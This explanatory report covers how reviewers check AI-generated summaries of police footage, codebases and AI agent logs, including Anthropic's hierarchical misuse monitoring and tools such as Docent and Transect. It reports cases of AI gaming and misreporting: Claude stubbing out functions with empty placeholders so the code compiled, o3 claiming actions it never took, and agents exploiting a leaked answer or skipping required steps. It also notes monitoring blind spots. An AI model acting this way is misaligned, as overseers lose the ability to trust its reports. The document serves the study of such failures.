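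In England, Hertfordshire Constabulary tried a tool that turns the audio of video interviews with domestic-abuse victims into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the tool's statements were harder to read than officers' statements and that some contained hallucinations. The tool added 18.5 minutes of work per incident, according to a summary by Adams that the American Civil Liberties Union quotes.

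Adams and colleagues also asked 92 senior US officers, who had spent an average of 22 years approving reports, to rate a set of 80 reports, 20 of them written with Draft One. The officers could not tell which reports involved AI. They rated the AI-assisted ones no better overall and less accurate, with accuracy dropping from about the 50th percentile to the 36th.

This result is only suggestive. The ratings measure how accurate the reports seemed, not how well they matched the footage. Accuracy was also one of five qualities the officers rated, and its *p*-value was 0.038. If AI made no difference to any of the five and the ratings were independent, there would still be an 18% chance of at least one *p*-value that low. The finding that experienced supervisors couldn't recognise AI drafts matters more for oversight, because they can't give those drafts extra scrutiny unless somebody labels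 them.

Adams concludes that no independent evaluation supports vendors' claims that the software is faster and better. Techdirt reports that neither Axon nor the police in Lafayette, who use Draft One, would provide data to back up those claims. VIDIZMO, which sells software for analysing body-camera footage, is more cautious and recommends linking every AI claim to an exact timestamp and clip, and treating summaries as leads for a person to review, not as findings of fact. Mustafa and Husain similarly argue that a person should verify every AI output about body-camera footage before it enters a record. They warn that a timestamp can make a false claim look as if somebody has already checked it.

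Some police departments have adopted the software, while others have found that it doesn't help. Some prosecutors have refused to accept the results. In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, announced that they would not take reports with AI-written narratives. Resch recounts in *Generative Suspicion* that one draft had placed an officer at a scene where the officer had not been.

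The ACLU opposes any use of AI to draft police reports. Stanley (August 2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, added that vendors have an interest in what the reports contain. Axon, one such vendor, also makes Tasers, and could benefit if drafts described their use favourably or left it out. Years earlier, a maker of licence-plate readers had advised police in a training slideshow to leave its equipment out of reports if possible. Stanley doubts that any company is distorting AI drafts yet, but outsiders would struggle to tell, because they don't know which models or instructions the products use.

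It would be easier to investigate if departments kept the original drafts. Once the software deletes the draft an officer has edited, nobody can tell which sentences the AI wrote, which errors the officer corrected and which ones the officer missed. Stanley cites the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, which argues that Axon designed Draft One to avoid revealing the AI's role. Since 2026, a California law, SB 524, has required police to disclose AI use in a report and to keep the first draft as long as the final version. By comparing both versions with the footage, an auditor could measure what officers miss, much as Yesil recommends for hospitals.

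## What changes when the source is a codebase or an AI agent's work log?

A reviewer who doubts a claim about a book or a video can only look at the source again. With code, the reviewer can also run the program to check what it does, and have software search every file to check how it is structured. These checks can settle in minutes a claim that would take weeks to verify by reading. A reviewer can also run exact searches on the log of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, because the log consists largely of commands and program output. But checking a claim about why the agent succeeded or failed usually still requires reading the log.

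### Testing one claim about a codebase

Suppose the council's payment system has 500,000 lines of code, and an AI summary includes the claim "All payments pass through one validation function." The function should reject any payment with a negative amount or an expired card. A developer would need about 1,250 hours to read all the code, but can check this claim much faster.

One way to check the claim is to run the program. The developer temporarily makes the function reject everything, then runs the system's automatic tests, which make pretend payments. If any payment still succeeds, it has bypassed the function and the claim is false. If they all fail, the claim holds for every kind of payment in the tests. But if nobody wrote a test for the overnight job that retries failed card payments, the tests provide no evidence about it.

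The developer can also search for each line that contacts the bank's payment service, since every payment has to reach the bank. *Static analysis*, which uses software to examine code without running it, can then trace which functions call which and list the routes to those lines. In this example, it shows that the overnight job skips the validation function, so the claim is false.

If static analysis had found no such route, that would support the claim better than the tests could, but it still wouldn't make the claim certain. The software can miss a call whose target is set while the program runs, for instance from a settings file, and it can't examine a script kept on another server. It may also list routes that the program never takes.

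The developer still has to read the validation function, which might be 60 lines long. Someone may have switched off the card check during an outage and never restored it, so payments would pass through the function without proper validation. Reading the function also helps the developer judge whether the overnight route matters. That route may skip the function deliberately because the system validated those payments the first time, but a card could have expired since then.

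Other claims in a summary of the same codebase call for different checks:

| Claim | Quick check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "The website rejects negative amounts." | Submit one | Whether the phone line does too |
| "Nothing uses the old login code." | Search for calls to it | Calls that the program chooses while running |
| "The system can handle 1,000 payments a minute." | Simulate that many | Whether real traffic behaves the same way |
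| "The developers split the code in two to simplify audits." | Ask them, or search their old discussions | Everything, if nobody recorded the reason |

Code also makes some omissions easier to find. Software can list every web page, scheduled job and connection to an outside service, and the reviewer can compare that list with the summary. If the summary covers 11 of 12 scheduled jobs, the comparison will show which one is missing. Somebody still has to decide whether that omission matters, and the list won't show that a rule inside one function gives certain customers a discount.

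A summary based on a codebase's comments and documentation needs particular care. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so a comment can be wrong for years without causing a test to fail.

### What tests could and couldn't replace at Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI translated Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, with about 64 copies working at once at the peak. The change added just over a million lines, which would take more than 2,500 hours to read at 400 lines an hour.

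Sumner, who created Bun, needed to know whether the new code behaved like the old code. Bun already had a large collection of automated tests in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one operating system, the 60,624 tests included nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. The new version passed them all on six platforms before Sumner merged it into the main codebase.

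The new version still had at least 19 faults that the old one didn't have. The team has since fixed them all. In one, Claude had copied an instruction into a kind of check that Rust removes from builds meant for users, so page reloading worked in developers' builds but failed in some cases in users' builds. In another, the new version crashed on certain text with an odd number of bytes, where the old one had ignored the last byte.

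A third fault cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit real projects could reach. A comment beside the number that set this limit marked it as a "stand-in" until a later phase of the work. A search for words like "stand-in" would have found it, though probably among many harmless results.

The old version also had many bugs despite the tests. The new one fixes 128 that remain in the last Zig version, including memory leaks. After merging the new code, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review. It also ran the parts of Bun that read file formats 100 billion times on automatically generated input, which led to around 15 proposed fixes.

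Two further copies of Claude reviewed each change during the translation. Each saw only the changed lines, not the reasoning behind them, and was told to assume the code was wrong. The reviewers caught real faults, including one that would have made the program release the same memory twice. But both the reviewers and the tests missed the 19 known faults. Sumner also read much of the code alongside the original and checked that the reviewers were catching real differences.

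At one stage, Claude made the code compile by replacing the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. A progress report that "all the code now compiles" would have been accurate but almost worthless. Claude stopped doing this within hours after Sumner changed the instructions.

Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so outside checks are valuable. Willison (2026), who writes a programming blog, tested the claim that Anthropic's Claude Code already ran on the new version. One search of the installed program found the number of a Bun version that hadn't yet been fully released, and another found the names of 563 Rust files. This is strong evidence that Anthropic was using the new code, but not that the code worked well.

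The tests could replace so much reading because they already described how Bun should behave. A council that asks an AI to write both a new payment system and its tests doesn't have that advantage. If the AI misunderstands a rule about refunds, it may put the same mistake in both, and every test will pass.

### How Anthropic summarises computer use

Agent logs can be far longer than a codebase. A single test task can require 100 million to 1 billion tokens, according to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026).

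*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic uses staged summarisation to look for misuse when Claude operates a computer for a user. A model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens. It then summarises many of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and cites representative interactions.

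The second stage can reveal patterns that no single interaction shows. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from someone running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and only the user's other requests show which.

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team, which uses the system, compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the activity was harmful. Both figures include summaries with minor deficiencies. Because the team judged the summaries only for that purpose, one that passed might not be good enough for someone checking whether the agent had done its job properly.

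Even a small error rate at the first stage can matter at the second. If a report on one user draws on 200 interaction summaries, and 4% of them aren't accurate enough, it will rely on about eight unreliable summaries.

Sumers and colleagues call the second-stage reports highly reliable, but publish no accuracy figure for them. They also compared the system's harm classifications with reviewers' verdicts, but didn't publish the results. If a reviewer agrees that a report suggests misuse, they read the interactions it cites and a random sample of the others. The random sample is a good safeguard, because the model may have cited the few interactions that best fit its conclusion. But a report that makes harmful activity look innocent wouldn't trigger this check.

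### Searching and grouping many logs

Researchers who test agents often want to know what went wrong across hundreds of attempts. In *Introducing Docent* (2025), Meng, Huang and colleagues present a tool from the research lab Transluce that does three things with logs:

1. It summarises each log, with links from the summary to the relevant steps.
2. It searches all the logs for something the user describes, such as "cases where the agent needed to connect to the Internet but failed".
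3. It groups the results by theme.

Meng and colleagues used Docent to analyze GPT-4o's attempts to solve 79 security puzzles. Docent reported that the agent often tried to use software that wasn't installed. When the researchers installed the missing software and gave the agent internet access, its success rate rose from 68.6% to 78%. They could test the explanation by acting on it, much as a developer tests a claim about code by running the program.

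Docent can also restart an agent from an earlier point in its log with something changed. In one puzzle, an agent found the answer in a file the designers had exposed by accident. With the answer removed, the agent failed in ten further attempts, which suggests it had depended on the leak.

Meng and colleagues acknowledged that Docent's summaries "often contain false positives" and left measuring their accuracy for later. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Docent on 2,184 logs, with GPT-5 as the reader. For some behaviours, such as agents checking their own work, it compared how often agents succeeded in logs that Docent flagged and in logs it didn't. That comparison doesn't show how many flags were correct or how many problems Docent missed.

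Mohl and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake. They used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for four flaws in tests of AI agents, and compared the results with human grades on a sample of the logs.

| Flaw | Model | Flawed logs flagged | Sound logs passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could find the answer without doing the task | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% | 0.50 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% | 0.50 |
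| The agent could guess the answer | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 86% | 0.74 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 94% | 0.54 |
| The required answer format was unclear | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 97% | 0.30 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 89% | 0.37 |
| The agent's tools were broken | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 89% | 0.27 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 92% | 0.14 |

The models did worst on broken tools. Commands often fail in agent logs, and deciding whether a failure is the test designer's fault requires knowing what the designer intended. In one test, installing missing software was part of the task, but the models reported its absence as a flaw.

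The true rates could differ considerably from those in the table. GPT-5.4's 74% for broken tools has a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 100%, because few logs had that flaw. The graders could also see the models' findings while they worked, which may have made their verdicts more alike. The results measure how well models detect specific flaws and don't directly measure the accuracy of general summaries, though a summary meant to mention such flaws depends on the same ability.

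Exact searches are more dependable when the wording is predictable. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), Dubois, Zorer and colleagues describe looking for cases where a model had refused a task. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways. A search for "command not found" is more dependable because that error message has the same wording each time.

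Dubois and colleagues also warn that models sometimes report things that are clearly not in a log. Requiring models to cite the relevant lines reduces these false claims. The researchers recommend that people also check a sample of the logs a model didn't flag, to estimate what it misses.

Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a guide to the current version of Docent, separates exact queries, such as counting failed attempts, from questions that a model must read the logs to answer. The guide warns that a model asked to compare two logs will probably report a difference even if there isn't a valid one. It is safer to have the model assess each log separately, for instance by estimating how long the agent spent exploring files, and then compare the results.

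In Docent, a reviewer may also have to follow more than one link to reach the original log lines. Transluce says that each stage of an analysis can cite only the material it received. If one stage summarises the logs and the next groups those summaries, the second stage's report will cite only the summaries.

### A summary of 13 million tokens

In *Transect* (2026), Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues present a tool that places an agent's activities on a timeline, with links to the log. They demonstrate it on one attempt by Claude Opus 4.7 to research a machine-learning question and write a paper. The attempt produced about 13 million tokens, which would take around 660 hours to read at the speed of ordinary prose.

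Some of the timeline comes directly from the log, such as the human operator's messages and the number of tokens used. For other parts, a model chose labels, such as which stage of research the agent was in. These labels suggest that the agent mostly did practical work and writing, with little sustained effort to develop hypotheses. A reviewer can check any label by opening the activity, but to confirm that there was little work on hypotheses, they would have to search the activities with other labels for hypothesis work that the model mislabelled.

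Transect can also have several models choose labels, and it can report how often they agree. Pilditch and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't make the labels correct, and that showing they are correct would usually require a human expert's verdicts.

### Why some summaries copy parts of the log exactly

A small change in a command can greatly change its effect. On many computers, `rm -r backups/old` deletes one folder of old backups. Adding a space, as in `rm -r backups /old`, deletes the entire backups folder and a separate folder called "old". A model could easily summarise both as "The agent deleted the old backups."

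For this reason, some systems keep important parts of a log word for word. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that summarises failed attempts at security tasks so that the agent can do better next time. It works through a log ten steps at a time, using the previous summary as context. It copies every command exactly, along with details such as software versions and memory addresses, and condenses only repetitive reasoning and uninformative output.

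Some output, such as a long error report, is too intricate for the model to copy reliably. The model instead writes a placeholder, and an ordinary program replaces it with the original text. Each summary can include up to three placeholders. The agent became better at the tasks, but the whole system contributed, so the improvement doesn't show how accurate the summaries were.

As with quotations in a debate, a program can confirm that each copied command or error message appears in the log. But exact copying doesn't prevent omissions, because if the model fails to identify an error as important, it may not insert the report that explains it.

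A raw log has the opposite weakness, since it contains every detail but makes the important ones hard to find. In *MESA* (2026), Zhao, Chen and colleagues compared five ways of storing agent logs, including a text summary and the raw record. They tested all 31 possible combinations by having a model answer questions about what the agents had done. For most types of question, the best combination included more than one of the five but not all of them. This supports giving a reviewer a short summary with selected extracts, although the tests used a model rather than a human reader.

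### The agent's own report

Most people who use an agent read its final report rather than its log. That report may include things that never happened. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* lists an investigation into the tendency of OpenAI's o3 model to claim actions it had not taken. A separate model that summarises the log can compare each claimed action with the recorded commands.

A correct report from an agent can also hide a problem. In one test that Mohl and colleagues examined, the agent had to run three programs and give the labels of two lines in the resulting chart. It found the labels in the code that draws the chart and never ran the programs. A reader could not have learned this from the answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 found it in the log, and a human grader confirmed that the shortcut was a serious flaw in the test.

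After a long task, the agent may no longer have access to everything it did. In the research attempt that Pilditch and colleagues examined, software shortened the agent's working record eight times to make room for new material, and helper agents produced 89% of the tokens. The main agent's final account of such a task would therefore depend partly on other summaries and could lose details, like any staged summary.

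An independent summary has its own weaknesses. Transect, for example, labels each helper agent according to the instructions it received, which may differ from what it did. If the main agent asked a helper to check the citations in a paper, a summary based on those instructions could include the claim "A helper checked the citations" even if the helper had stopped halfway. The reviewer would need the helper's log to find out whether it had finished.

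Comparing the agent's report with the order of events in the log is often the most useful check. Suppose an agent working on the council's payment system reports that all 200 tests passed. A search of the log finds a test run with that result, but the agent edited the validation function after that run. The developer can rerun the tests to find out whether the edited code passes.
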